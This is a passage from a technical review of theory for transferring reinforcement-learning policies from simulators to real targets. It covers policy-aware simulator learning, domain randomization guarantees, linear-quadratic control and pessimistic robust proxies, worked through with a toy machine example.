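A bound that uses the largest error over all states and actions is hard to apply, because nobody can check them all. Luo and colleagues also present a version that only requires the model to be accurate on average over its training data, but this bound has an extra term that grows as the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. At γ = 0.95, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 between the two policies' actions adds 113 to the bound, although the maximum return is only 20. The divergence for an optimised policy is usually much larger than 0.01.

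The alternative is to change how the simulator learns. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the simulator whose largest error in return, over all policies of interest, is as small as possible:

min over simulators of max over policies of |V_sim(π) − V_0(π)|.

Ordinary training minimises the average prediction error, which can use a network's capacity on details that don't affect return. For example, static on a television in the background is hard to predict but doesn't affect any policy's return, so a simulator that leaves it out can still be perfect by the new criterion.

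Searching over all policies takes too much computation, so the paper bounds the largest error in return by quantities that are easier to work with. One result assumes that no policy of interest visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data. The error in return is then at most κ times a weighted average of the prediction error on the data. This guarantee is weak when a policy often visits states and actions that are rare in the data. For example, if a policy spends half its time where the data have 1% of their observations, κ is at least 50.

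To improve the coverage, Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP", which has the real environment's dynamics but uses the simulator's Wasserstein error for each action as the reward. An agent trained on this reward seeks out the simulator's mistakes. The paper proves that the largest error in return is at most γL times the best return in the Error-MDP, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the simulator's values. For the unbreakable simulator, an error-seeking agent would always work fast, collecting 0.1 per step until the real machine broke, for a return of 0.69. The bound is therefore 0.95 × 20 × 0.69 = 13.10, which again equals the true error.

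The paper calls this a duality and describes the two problems as equivalent, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. Prediction errors don't always change the return, because they can cancel out along a trajectory or have no effect on reward. An agent that seeks out prediction errors might spend its time watching television static if the simulator could never match it.

The resulting algorithm alternates between the agent and the simulator. A critic network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, the agent collects real data where the critic detects large errors, and the simulator trains on those data. Dann and colleagues prove that a regularised version of this process converges, on average over the rounds, if both sides use learning methods whose average regret goes to zero. (Regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight.) They acknowledge that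 standard neural network training does not satisfy the assumptions behind some of the strongest results of this kind.

Another theorem concerns simulators trained by maximum likelihood, as usual, while an adversary picks the policies. According to the paper's summary, the average error in return vanishes if the average regret does. But the bound includes the randomness of the real environment, which remains even when the simulator is perfect. For always-fast on a machine with p = 0.9, the bound for a perfect simulator is about 90, more than four times the maximum return. The proof drops a term that would have subtracted this randomness, and keeping that term would fix the bound.

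The paper also proves that maximum likelihood can be a poor way to minimise total variation distance. In its example, a coin usually has a 1/4 chance of heads but occasionally has a 3/4 chance. Maximum likelihood predicts the average chance, but predicting 1/4 gives the smallest expected distance. After T rounds, the average extra error is of order T^(−1/4) for maximum likelihood and at most of order T^(−1/2) for a method that minimises the distance directly. However, the coin changes from round to round, while the dynamics of a real environment typically stay the same. The paper notes that both approaches reach the faster rate for a single fixed distribution.

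In experiments on five simulated control tasks, the new algorithm reduced prediction error in sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On a pendulum task, its average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while its error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the ordinary simulator trained only on the initial data, which contained few observations from those regions.

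Dann and colleagues also ran a test closer to the question of transfer. They used each method to learn a simulator from a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a standard physics simulation, and then trained a new policy only in the learned simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while policies from simulators trained by maximum likelihood on data from a reward-seeking agent failed on three. The methods differed in both how they collected data and how they trained the simulator, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more.

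*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) takes a more direct approach in a video game with ten heroes. The researchers repeatedly retrain the world model on the current policy's newest real games, which corrects the model in the situations the policy has begun to steer toward. They also keep the policy close to the best one found so far, which they replace only when a new policy beats it in real games. The final policy won 70% of its real games on one of the game's two sides. The paper observes that a policy's exploitation of model errors can't be detected within the learned model, so its evaluation counts only real games.

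Both methods need repeated access to the target environment during training. Zero-shot transfer doesn't allow this, so engineers can't run an error-seeking agent there to find out where their simulators are wrong.

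## When the policy with the best average still does well in the target

Domain randomization uses no data from the target, yet the policies it produces often work there. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the best average over the simulators gets nearly as much return in the target as the best policy for the target would. The conditions include that the target is one of the simulators and that the task is long enough. Their results limit how far the policy falls short of the best one, but not how much its average overestimates its return in the target. That average can be far too high even when no better policy exists.

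### Working out which environment it is

Chen and colleagues model domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process (latent MDP). Each episode lasts H steps and takes place in one of M environments, chosen uniformly at random. The agent is not told which environment it is in, but its policy may use its memory of the episode so far. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and are not discounted, so the return is at most H.

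To see how this helps, suppose the operator's machine is repairable. A broken machine still pays nothing, but at each step it has a 10% chance of running again. She will have it for 1,000 steps, and it has either p = 1 or p = 0.8. (She can also switch a running machine off, which has the same effect as a breakdown. This is never useful, but it means that she can reach every state on both machines.)

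On the machine with p = 0.8, always working fast now earns about 0.33 per step, because the machine runs for five steps on average and then stands idle for ten. Working slowly earns 0.4. The policy with the best average works fast until the first breakdown, waits for the repair, and works slowly from then on, because only the machine with p = 0.8 can break down. On the unbreakable machine this policy earns 1,000. On the machine with p = 0.8 it earns 5 from the fast steps, nothing during the repair and 394 from the remaining 985 steps, for a total of 399, compared with 400 for working slowly throughout.

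If breakdowns are permanent, as in the original example, memory comes too late to help. Working fast until the first breakdown is still the policy with the best average, but with p = 0.8 it earns only 5. (With discounting, the returns on this machine were 4.17 for always-fast and 8 for always-slow.)

| Target with p = 0.8, 1,000 steps | Permanent breakdowns | Repairable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over the two simulators | 502.5 | 699.5 |
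| Return in the target | 5 | 399 |
| Return of always-slow in the target | 400 | 400 |
| Shortfall against always-slow | 395 | 1 |
| Overestimate | 497.5 | 300.5 |

(These figures leave out a gain of one or two points from working fast in the last few steps, when there is little left to lose.)

Repairs reduce the loss from 395 to 1, but the average still overestimates the return by 300.5. This is because half of the average comes from an unbreakable machine that the operator doesn't have, and no policy can earn 1,000 on the one she does have. Over 2,000 steps, the loss would still be 1, but the overestimate would be 600.5.

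#### What is lost without memory

A policy without memory can't change its behaviour after a breakdown, because a repaired machine looks the same as one that never broke. If the operator must work fast with the same probability whenever the machine is running, the best average comes from always working fast, which earns 1,000 on the unbreakable machine and about 336 on the other. The loss in the target is 64 instead of 1, and it grows in proportion to H.

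Chen and colleagues conclude that both randomization and memory are essential to their guarantee. An agent that has never trained in an environment like the target may not have learned how to act there. Even an agent that has trained in one needs memory to recognize it. In practice, memory usually means a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network learns to identify the environment without being programmed to, because doing so raises its average return.

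### How the loss grows with the length of the task

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The target is one of the M simulators, and there are finitely many states and actions.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average among all policies with memory.
- In every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses its actions well. D is called the diameter.
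- For the strongest result, any two simulators differ noticeably somewhere. For at least one state and action, the L1 distance between their next-state probabilities is at least δ.

With S states, the bounds on suboptimality are as follows, up to a constant factor.

| Assumptions | Bound on suboptimality |
|---|---|
| All of them | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴ |
| All except the minimum difference δ | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
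| Neither the diameter nor the minimum difference | Can be of order H |

The loss grows only as a power of the logarithm of H in the first case and roughly as the square root of H in the second. The loss per step therefore goes to zero as the task gets longer, because the agent loses return while identifying the environment early on and benefits from that knowledge for the rest of the episode.

The bounds are too loose to show that a particular policy will do well. The repairable machine meets all the assumptions, with M = 2, S = 2, D = 10 and δ = 0.4. With H = 1,000 and the unknown constant set to 1, the first bound on the loss is about 2 million and the second is about 2,500. The maximum return is only 1,000, and the actual loss is 1. Fickinger and colleagues tighten the first bound by removing H from the squared logarithm, which reduces it to about 150,000 in this example.

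#### The proof

It is hard to say what the policy with the best average actually does, since all we know about it is that no other policy has a higher average. Chen and colleagues get around this by comparing it with a policy they can analyse. Suppose some policy π̂ loses at most C in each of the M environments, compared with the best policy for that environment. Its average loss is then at most C. The policy with the best average, π_DR, has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C:

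(1/M) Σ_k [V_k(π*_k) − V_k(π_DR)] ≤ C,

where π*_k is the best policy for environment k. None of these losses can be negative. Even if the entire loss falls on the target, it is therefore at most MC.

The remaining step is to find a good π̂. A policy with memory can learn during the episode, so any learning algorithm is a candidate. Its regret is how much less return it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start, and an algorithm with low regret in every environment gives a small C. In the repairable machine example, working fast until the first breakdown loses at most about 1 on either machine, so the policy with the best average can lose at most about 2. This bound is much tighter than the ones from the general formulas, which have to cover every problem with the same M, D and δ.

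When the environments differ by at least δ, the paper's candidate works by elimination. It takes two of the remaining environments and goes to the state where they differ most for some action. It tries that action many times, then discards the environment that fits the results less well. Because the dynamics are still unknown, the way to that state may be unknown too, so the candidate follows the fastest route for each environment in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the true environment reaches the state at least half the time. After at most M − 1 eliminations, one environment remains, and the candidate follows the best policy for it.

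Without a minimum difference, two environments can be too similar to tell apart. The candidate then acts optimistically, following the best policy for whichever remaining environment offers the highest reward per step. If the rewards are as high as they would be in that environment, the candidate loses nothing, even if it is actually in a different one. If they are lower, evidence against that environment builds up until the candidate discards it. This strategy has a regret of about D√(MH log(MH)), and multiplying by M gives the bound in the table.

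The factor of M reflects a weakness of averages. Each environment counts for only 1/M of the average, so training can produce a policy that does much worse in one environment and slightly better in all the others.

#### Limits that apply to every policy

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any policy with memory, however it was trained, there is a set of M environments and a target among them where the policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH). The proof requires at least 100 environments and a sufficiently long horizon. A simpler case is a gambler facing M slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the others. She needs many plays to find out which one, and loses a little on most of them. Replacing the average with another training objective therefore could not avoid the square root of H in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds still differ in how they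 depend on M and D.

In their example of a loss of order H without a finite diameter, the agent chooses among M doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the others lead to rooms that give no reward. The good room is behind a different door in each environment, and the agent can't come back out. It has no information about which door is right before it chooses, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. An agent that chooses at random has an average return of about H/M over the environments, and its expected return in each environment is also about H/M. Its forecast is therefore correct, even though it misses nearly all of the available return. By contrast, the repairable machine example had a large overestimate and almost no loss.

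#### Continuous ranges of parameters

Engineers usually draw friction or mass from a continuous range, so the number of simulators, M, is infinite. Chen and colleagues replace 1/M with ν, the probability that a randomly drawn simulator lies within distance ε of the target. The bound becomes the regret of a learning algorithm divided by ν, plus Lε, where L limits how fast the return changes with distance. A larger ε increases ν, which reduces the first term, but it also increases Lε.

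This gets difficult with many parameters. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 for their robotic arm. If an engineer draws that many independently and uniformly, the probability that each falls within a tenth of its range on either side of the true value is 0.2⁹⁵, or about 1 in 10⁶⁶. But many parameters hardly affect the return, and the theorem allows a distance that gives them little weight.

The theorem's smoothness condition covers only the trained policy's return, which isn't enough to guarantee that the policy is near-optimal in the target. Suppose the target has a shortcut that no other simulator has. The trained policy never takes it, so its return is the same in the target as in similar simulators, and the condition holds. But that return can still be lower than the best achievable return in the target by an amount of order H. The result therefore also needs the best achievable return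 to vary smoothly near the target.

### Fitting the simulators to data from the target

An engineer who has a fixed set of logged transitions from the target (state, action, next state) can use them to choose the weights in the average. Fickinger and colleagues study this approach, called offline domain randomization. The engineer fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters to these transitions by maximum likelihood, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

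They prove that the fit is consistent, meaning that as N grows, the distribution's mean converges to the target's true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The main assumptions are that some simulator setting matches the target exactly, that the parameters have known bounds, that every recorded transition is reasonably likely under every distribution considered, and that only the true parameters, with no spread, can reproduce the target's dynamics on the logged states and actions. With an additional smoothness condition, the fit converges almost surely, that is, with probability 1.

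For a finite set of simulators, if the fit gives the target a weight of α, the argument from the previous proof bounds the suboptimality by C/α instead of MC. The overestimate is at most (1 − α) times the maximum return, since only the other simulators contribute to the error. Both bounds tighten as α approaches 1. In the original machine example with p = 0.8, training switches from fast to slow once the simulator with p = 0.8 has more than about 76% of the weight. Data collected beforehand can therefore help even when breakdowns are permanent and memory during the episode comes too late.

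Consistency doesn't establish how many transitions are enough, so it gives no bound on return for a log of a given size. Consistency also depends on what the log contains. If the operator always worked slowly, her log has no information about p. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the fit approaches the set of all distributions that explain the data equally well, but the fit could end up anywhere in that set.

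A wrong distribution can also fit the machine's data as well as the true parameters do. The likelihood of each transition is its average probability over the fitted distribution, as if the simulator drew new parameters at every step. For a fast step, this average depends only on the mean of p. Data from a machine with p = 0.9 therefore fit a half-and-half mixture of p = 1 and p = 0.8 exactly as well as they fit p = 0.9, however long the log is. But the always-fast policy averages 12.08 over the mixture and earns 6.90 on the machine. The assumption that only the true parameters can reproduce the dynamics rules this case out. That assumption is more plausible for a robot whose sensors and motors have noise of a known size, because a spread in the parameters would then show up as extra noise.

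When no simulator matches the target, Fickinger and colleagues bound a policy's suboptimality in the target by its suboptimality under the fitted distribution's mean dynamics plus 4H²Δ, where Δ is the largest total variation distance between those mean dynamics and the target's. Their proof gives a smaller second term, 2H²Δ. With H = 1,000 and Δ = 0.001, even this smaller term is 2,000, twice the maximum return. The first term can also be large, because ordinary domain randomization doesn't optimise return under the mean dynamics. For the half-and-half mixture, Δ is zero, but training still selects always-fast and loses 1.10.

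### Linear-quadratic control

The results of Chen and colleagues require a finite number of actions, but domain randomization can have guarantees without that requirement. In linear-quadratic control, a standard test case in control theory, the action can be any list of real numbers. The next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where x is the state, u is the action, and A and B are matrices. The controller, u = Kx, has no memory. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in x and u, and the aim is a low average cost per step, so an optimistic forecast here is one that is too low.

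Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study an engineer who runs N experiments on the target, estimates A and B, and draws simulators uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate. They prove that the resulting controller's suboptimality in the target falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant. The proof requires the target to be truly linear, N to be large and the region to be small. Their more general bound also contains a term proportional to the variance of the simulators' parameters. If the engineer keeps that variance fixed, the bound does not shrink to zero as she collects more data.

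Optimising the average leads to a more cautious choice in this problem than in the machine example. If a controller fails to stabilise a system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. A controller that fails on any set of simulators with positive probability therefore has an infinite average cost, so training can't accept failure on those simulators in exchange for better results on the rest. Fujinami and colleagues give an example in which the state is a single number that grows by 5% per step without control, but the engineer estimates 1%. The best controller for her estimate leaves the true system growing by 0.76% per step, so its cost is infinite. If her simulators had included a range of growth rates around 5%, training would have rejected that controller.

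In their experiments on a three-dimensional system, domain randomization stabilised the target with less data than treating the estimate as exact did. It also improved faster than robust control, which optimises for the worst case in the confidence region. They do not prove the advantage with little data, and their theorem requires more data for domain randomization than for treating the estimate as exact.

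#### A good controller with a poor forecast

The 1/N bound applies to suboptimality, and forecasts improve more slowly. Consider a target in which the next state is x + u plus noise with variance 1, and the cost per step is x² + u². The best controller has a cost of 1.618. In the engineer's simulators, the next state is instead ax + u plus noise, and the coefficient a is nearly the same in all of them.

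| Value of a in the simulators | Forecast cost | Cost in the target | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 1.548 | 1.623 | 0.005 |
| 1.05 | 1.693 | 1.623 | 0.005 |
| 1.10 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 0.021 |

Halving the error in a cuts the suboptimality to about a quarter but only halves the error in the forecast. The cost in the target is at its minimum for the best controller, so a slightly wrong controller raises it very little, whereas the forecast changes in direct proportion to a small error in a. Errors in estimated parameters typically shrink as 1/√N, so the forecast error does too, while the suboptimality shrinks as 1/N. The forecast is too optimistic when the simulators are easier to control than the target and too pessimistic when they are harder.

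#### Finding the best average controller

Those results assume that the engineer can find the controller with the best average. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that gradient descent finds the best controller for a fixed sample of M systems if the systems are similar enough. The controller's excess average cost over the whole distribution then falls as 1/√M. In the one-dimensional example above, "similar enough" means that a may vary by no more than about 0.00000014. Even then, the bound requires about 24 million systems to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, although systems this similar are practically interchangeable. In simulations with much more varied systems, Fujinami and colleagues found no case where differences between the systems made gradient descent fail, except when no single controller could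 stabilise them all.

In practice, domain randomization draws new simulators throughout training. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that gradient descent with a new sample of systems at every step gets as close as desired to the best average cost, if each sample is large enough. The proof also requires the systems to be nearly identical. In the one-dimensional example, *a* could vary by only about a millionth.

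Their experiment used much more variety. They balanced a simulated pole on a cart, with pole lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, and compared drawing eight new systems at every step with reusing the same eight. Over 1,000 trials, drawing new systems took 22% more computing time but gave controllers with a lower average cost and less variation between trials, as one would expect from the selection term. Both papers' theorems concern the average over the source distribution, so they don't bound the cost in a particular target.

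### How many environments cover a range of targets

If the engineer doesn't know the target but knows what range it lies in, she can try to include a source close to every possible target. The inequality by Cho and colleagues suggests measuring closeness by the largest difference in any candidate policy's return between the source and the target. If that difference is at most ε, the best policy for the source does at most 2ε worse in the target than the best policy for the target.

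For machines with p between 0.8 and 1, always-fast returns between 4.17 and 20, and always-slow always returns 8. With ε = 1, eight sources are enough, placed where always-fast returns 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 19. Their values of p are far apart at the unreliable end and close together near p = 1, where a tiny change in p has a large effect on return. Evenly spaced values of p would require 37 sources. With ten parameters that each independently need eight values, there are about a billion combinations.

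Even when the sources cover the range, the policy with the best average can do poorly in the target. A cover guarantees that the best policy for some source is nearly optimal in the target, but the operator has to know which source that is. If she trains one policy on all eight sources, she gets always-fast, which averages 12, more than always-slow. On a machine where always-fast returns 5, she loses 3 and her forecast is 7 too high, even though one of her eight simulators matches that machine exactly.

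## Replacing the average with a lower bound on target return

To avoid overestimates, Zhang and colleagues train on their pessimistic proxy instead of the average. It is a function f(π) with

f(π) ≤ V_0(π) for every policy π.

This is called the pessimism principle. A policy trained to maximise a lower bound on target return will do at least as well in the target environment as the bound predicts. If rewards are never negative, f = 0 is a valid lower bound, but an agent that maximises it learns nothing. It is hard to build a bound high enough to be useful without any data from the target environment.

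### What a pessimistic proxy can lose

Let π_f be the policy with the highest proxy value and π* the best policy for the target. The decomposition that gave the bound of 2G for the average proxy works here too, with f in place of A:

V_0(π*) − V_0(π_f) = [V_0(π*) − f(π*)] + [f(π*) − f(π_f)] + [f(π_f) − V_0(π_f)].

The second bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than π_f. The third can't be positive either, because f is a lower bound. Therefore

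V_0(π*) − V_0(π_f) ≤ V_0(π*) − f(π*).

The right-hand side is the slack of f at π*, the amount by which the bound falls short of the true return. Zhang and colleagues state this lemma with the largest slack over all policies, but their proof gives a stronger result that uses only the slack at π*. The bound can therefore be very loose for bad policies without weakening the guarantee. Suppose f gives always-slow its exact return of 8 and gives always-fast 0. The largest slack is 6.90, but the slack is zero at always-slow, the best policy for the machine with p = 0.9, so training is certain to choose it.

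Average return over the training environments can underestimate the best policy's return in the target environment and overestimate the chosen policy's. A lower bound on target return rules out the overestimate.

### A higher bound can pick a worse policy

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, as long as the proxy stays conservative, "a higher proxy value directly translates into better performance". The lemma doesn't support this. Here are two possible lower bounds for the machine with p = 0.9:

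| | Bound A | Bound B | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-fast | 4 | 6.8 | 6.90 |
| Always-slow | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Policy chosen | Slow | Fast | |
| Guaranteed return | 5 | 6.8 | |
| Largest loss the lemma allows | 3 | 2 | |
| Actual loss | 0 | 1.10 | |

Bound B is higher for both policies and still valid, but the operator who uses it earns less. Her guaranteed return does rise, from 5 to 6.8, and the lemma now limits her loss to 2 instead of 3.

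The third bracket in the proof explains how this happens. If we keep it instead of dropping it, the loss is at most the slack at π* minus the slack at π_f. Raising a proxy therefore improves the choice only if it doesn't favour the wrong policies. Maximizing a bound that is 5 too low for every policy still selects the best one, but maximizing a bound that is nearly exact for some policies and loose for others may not.

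### Worst-case returns over uncertainty sets

Zhang and colleagues base their bounds on robust reinforcement learning, which trains an agent for the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. They assume the learner knows a radius Γ such that, for every state and action, the target's next-state distribution is within Γ of each source's. For each source k, state s and action a, they define U_k(s, a) as the set of all next-state distributions within Γ of the source's. The target's dynamics lie within every source's sets, so a policy's worst return over any one source's sets is a lower bound on its return in the target.

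To compute the worst case, they use a robust version of the Bellman operator. The ordinary operator updates a table of values Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It replaces each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The robust operator for source k uses the lowest expectation that the set allows:

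(T_k Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over q in U_k(s, a) of Σ_{s'} q(s') V(s'),

where V(s') is the average of Q(s', a') over the policy's actions in s'. Each application brings any two tables closer together by at least a factor of γ, so repeating it from any starting point leads to the same final table. This table holds the policy's worst-case return, known as its robust value.

With total variation distance, the minimum is simple to find because the worst distribution moves probability Γ from the best next states to the worst one. For a fast step on the unbreakable simulator with Γ = 0.1, the breakdown probability becomes 0.1, so the robust value of always-fast is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 6.90. For the simulator with p = 0.8, p falls to 0.7 and the robust value is 2.99.

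Unlike the CVaR of the training environments, this bound doesn't require the target to be a mixture of the sources. But it can be more pessimistic than necessary because it takes the minimum separately for each state and action. This kind of uncertainty set allows a floor that is slippery under a robot's left foot and sticky under its right, even if only a single friction coefficient is uncertain.

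### Two ways to combine the sources

With several sources, the operator has several valid lower bounds and has to combine them. Zhang and colleagues do this inside the Bellman update, so that every step draws on all the sources. Their averaged-operator proxy uses the mean of the sources' robust updates,

T_AO Q = (1/K) Σ_k T_k Q,

and their minimal-pessimism proxy uses the highest one for each state and action,

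T_MP Q = max over k of T_k Q.

Repeating either update leads to a single table, whose values form the proxy.

Neither proxy can exceed target return, for the same reason. Let M be the largest amount by which the proxy exceeds target return, over all states and actions, and suppose M is positive. At each step, every source's worst-case expectation is at most the expectation under the target's dynamics, because every source's set contains those dynamics. The same bound holds for the mean and maximum of the worst-case expectations. The proxy can therefore exceed target return at the current step only through its excess at the next state, which is at most M and is discounted to at most γM. This gives M ≤ γM, which is impossible when M is positive and γ is below 1.

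For always-fast with a radius of 0.1, the averaged operator treats the machine as if p were the mean of 0.9 and 0.7, which gives 4.17. Minimal pessimism uses 0.9 and gives 6.90. Other ways of combining the sources are also valid:

| Lower bound on the return of always-fast | Value |
|---|---|
| Robust value around the sources' mean dynamics | 4.17 |
| Averaged operator | 4.17 |
| Average of the two robust values | 4.94 |
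| Higher of the two robust values | 6.90 |
| Minimal pessimism | 6.90 |
| Robust value over the dynamics that both sets share | 6.90 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the averaged-operator proxy is at least as high as the robust value around the mean dynamics if the distance is total variation or Wasserstein. The minimal-pessimism proxy is at least as high as the averaged-operator proxy and every source's own robust value, and it never exceeds the robust value over the shared dynamics. The average of the robust values can be higher or lower than the averaged-operator proxy. It is higher for the machine but lower for the two simulated doors with a radius of 0.5, where always pushing scores 0.48, compared with 0.87 under the averaged operator.

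Minimal pessimism is exact for the machine because the two sets overlap only at p = 0.9. The unbreakable simulator implies that p is at least 0.9, and the other implies that it is at most 0.9. In a task with many states, the maximum can also come from different sources in different states. If one simulator is accurate on stairs and another on ice, and the radii reflect this, each step can use the better of the two, and the proxy may exceed the robust value of either source alone.

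To find the policy with the highest proxy value, the agent replaces V(s') in the update with the value of the best action in s'. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works for both proxies. By contrast, finding the policy with the highest plain average over several environments is NP-hard.

### The radius has to be right for every action

Suppose the operator knows that working slowly never breaks a machine, so she uses a radius of 0.1 for fast steps and 0 for slow ones. Always-slow keeps its value of 8 in both simulators, which is more than always-fast gets under either proxy. She therefore works slowly, which is the best choice for p = 0.9.

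Now suppose she is less sure and uses 0.1 for both actions. In the worst case, a slow step then also has a breakdown probability of 0.1, which reduces the return of always-slow to 0.4/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 2.76.

| Radius for fast / slow | Fast, averaged operator | Fast, minimal pessimism | Slow, both proxies | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 8 | Slow |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 4.17 | 6.90 | 2.76 | Fast |

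Every bound in the table is valid, but in the second row training picks the worse policy and loses 1.10. The lemma allows a loss of up to 5.24, which is the slack at always-slow. The wider radius lowers the slow policy's bound most because nearly all of that policy's return comes from a long future, which the worst case cuts short. Uniform caution about the dynamics can therefore favour the policy that takes its reward early, which here is the risky one.

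In this example, training under the averaged operator chooses always-slow as long as the radius for slow steps is below 0.048. Under minimal pessimism, the less pessimistic proxy, the radius has to be below 0.0084 because always-fast scores higher under it.

### Sources that do not resemble the target

Negative transfer occurs when a source that does not represent the target causes the agent to learn a worse policy than it would have learned without that source. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) measured how often this happens in a benchmark where some target data were available, comparing policies that used data from all sources with policies that used target data alone at five sample sizes. Using all sources made the policy materially worse in 8 to 21 of 30 runs, depending on the sample size, while a method that selected what to transfer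 made it materially worse in 0 to 8. A lower average error in the estimated values did not ensure a better policy, because the agent chooses actions by how their values rank.

The averaged-operator proxy gives a misleading source as much weight as any other, while minimal pessimism can ignore it. Suppose the operator adds a third simulator with p = 0.3, which is 0.6 away from the real machine, and gives it a radius of 0.6. In the worst case for that simulator, the machine is certain to break down at the first fast step. The averaged-operator score for always-fast drops from 4.17 to 2.03, but the minimal-pessimism score stays at 6.90 because the maximum comes from the unbreakable simulator.

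This protection depends on each source having its own radius. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues mostly assume a single radius for all sources, but they note that the methods extend to different radii. A single radius would have to be 0.6 to cover the new simulator, and always-fast would then score only 1.61 under minimal pessimism. They also suggest intuitively that sources unlike the target have lower robust values, so the maximum excludes them. With equal radii, however, the maximum comes from the most favourable source, whether or not it resembles the target.

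Adding a source with its own valid radius never lowers the minimal-pessimism proxy, which Zhang and colleagues present as avoiding negative transfer, but the chosen policy can still get worse. Suppose the operator has only the simulator with p = 0.8 and uses a radius of 0.1 for fast steps and 0.05 for slow ones. The proxy is 2.99 for always-fast and 4.10 for always-slow, so she works slowly and earns 8. Adding the unbreakable simulator with the same radii raises the proxy for always-fast to 6.90 and leaves always-slow at 4.10, so she switches to working fast. Her guaranteed return rises from 4.10 to 6.90, but her actual return falls from 8 to 6.90.

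### Training without pooling the data

Zhang and colleagues designed both proxies for settings where the sources can't share their raw data, such as vehicles that each learn in their own part of a city. The algorithm works like QAvg, except that each source moves its table towards its robust update and the server can take the maximum of the tables instead of their average. Less frequent exchanges reduce communication but slow convergence.

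When each source estimates its update from samples, taking the maximum brings back the optimizer's curse, which could push the proxy above target return. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates the bias by comparing the maximum over a large sample with the maximum over each half of that sample. As printed, their formula takes the maximum over individual estimates as well as over sources, so its expectation is the highest estimate that noise can produce. Averaging each source's estimates before taking the maximum would fix this.

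### Tests with a radius that just covers the shift

The main experiment uses a small textbook problem in which a robot collects empty cans by either searching for one or waiting for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a large reward, but a failed one drains the battery and brings a large penalty. Zhang and colleagues generated seven sources in which a search succeeds with probability 0.85 to 0.9, and a target in which it succeeds with probability 0.1. They set the radius to 0.8. The non-robust methods learned to search at both battery levels, while both pessimistic methods tended to wait and earned 195% more reward in the target.

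The radius of 0.8 was just wide enough to cover the shift, since 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The worst-case success probability for a search was therefore between 0.05 and 0.1, so the agent trained for conditions almost identical to the target. An engineer without target data would have had no particular reason to choose 0.8. With a radius of 0.3, the worst-case success probability would have been at least 0.55. The experiment shows how much pessimism can help when the radius is right, but it doesn't test a guessed radius.

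Zhang and colleagues also compared the policies' worst-case returns over small uncertainty sets around the target.

| Radius of the test set | Both pessimistic methods | Non-robust baseline | Policy trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 134.45 | 53.49 | 148.30 |
| 0.05 | 82.05 | 50.70 | 95.35 |
| 0.1 | 55.17 | 47.58 | 67.84 |

The advantage over the baseline falls from 151% to 16% as the test set widens. The two pessimistic methods score identically throughout, so this experiment can't show whether minimal pessimism improves on averaging. The baseline, which the paper calls domain randomization, is essentially QAvg, so it optimises return under the sources' mean dynamics. This makes little difference here because the seven sources are so similar.

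A second experiment with the same design involves assigning tasks to a computing cluster. Each new task overloads the cluster with probability 0.1 to 0.15 in the sources and 0.9 in the target. The radius is again 0.8, and the reported gain is 183%. The differences are smaller in a vehicle-routing problem, where the average route length is 4.01 for both pessimistic methods (standard deviation about 0.3) and 4.53 for the baseline (about 0.5).

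To test negative transfer, the researchers used FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. They built three sources at total variation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the target, making the third deliberately unrepresentative. Over ten random seeds with ten test episodes each, minimal pessimism earned more than the averaged operator. They report that it also earned more in pole balancing and in a version of the can-collecting robot task where searching rarely succeeds in most sources but succeeds 90% of the time in one. If the target in the robot task resembles the majority, taking the maximum would favour the misleadingly easy source unless its radius were about 0.8 or more.

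### SPiDR: penalising disagreement between simulators

Zhang and colleagues' method needs a radius and, in its basic form, a table with an entry for every state and action. *SPiDR* describes a version for physical robots, in which the pessimism applies to the safety limit. In place of the exact Wasserstein correction to the simulated cost, the algorithm uses disagreement between simulators. During training it

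1. draws a batch of simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomization, and runs the policy in each;
2. at every step, also computes the next state in n other random simulators, from the same state and action;
3. adds up the variances of these n predictions over all the coordinates of the state, which gives a disagreement v(s, a);
4. records the cost as c(s, a) + λv(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty;
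5. improves the policy with any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

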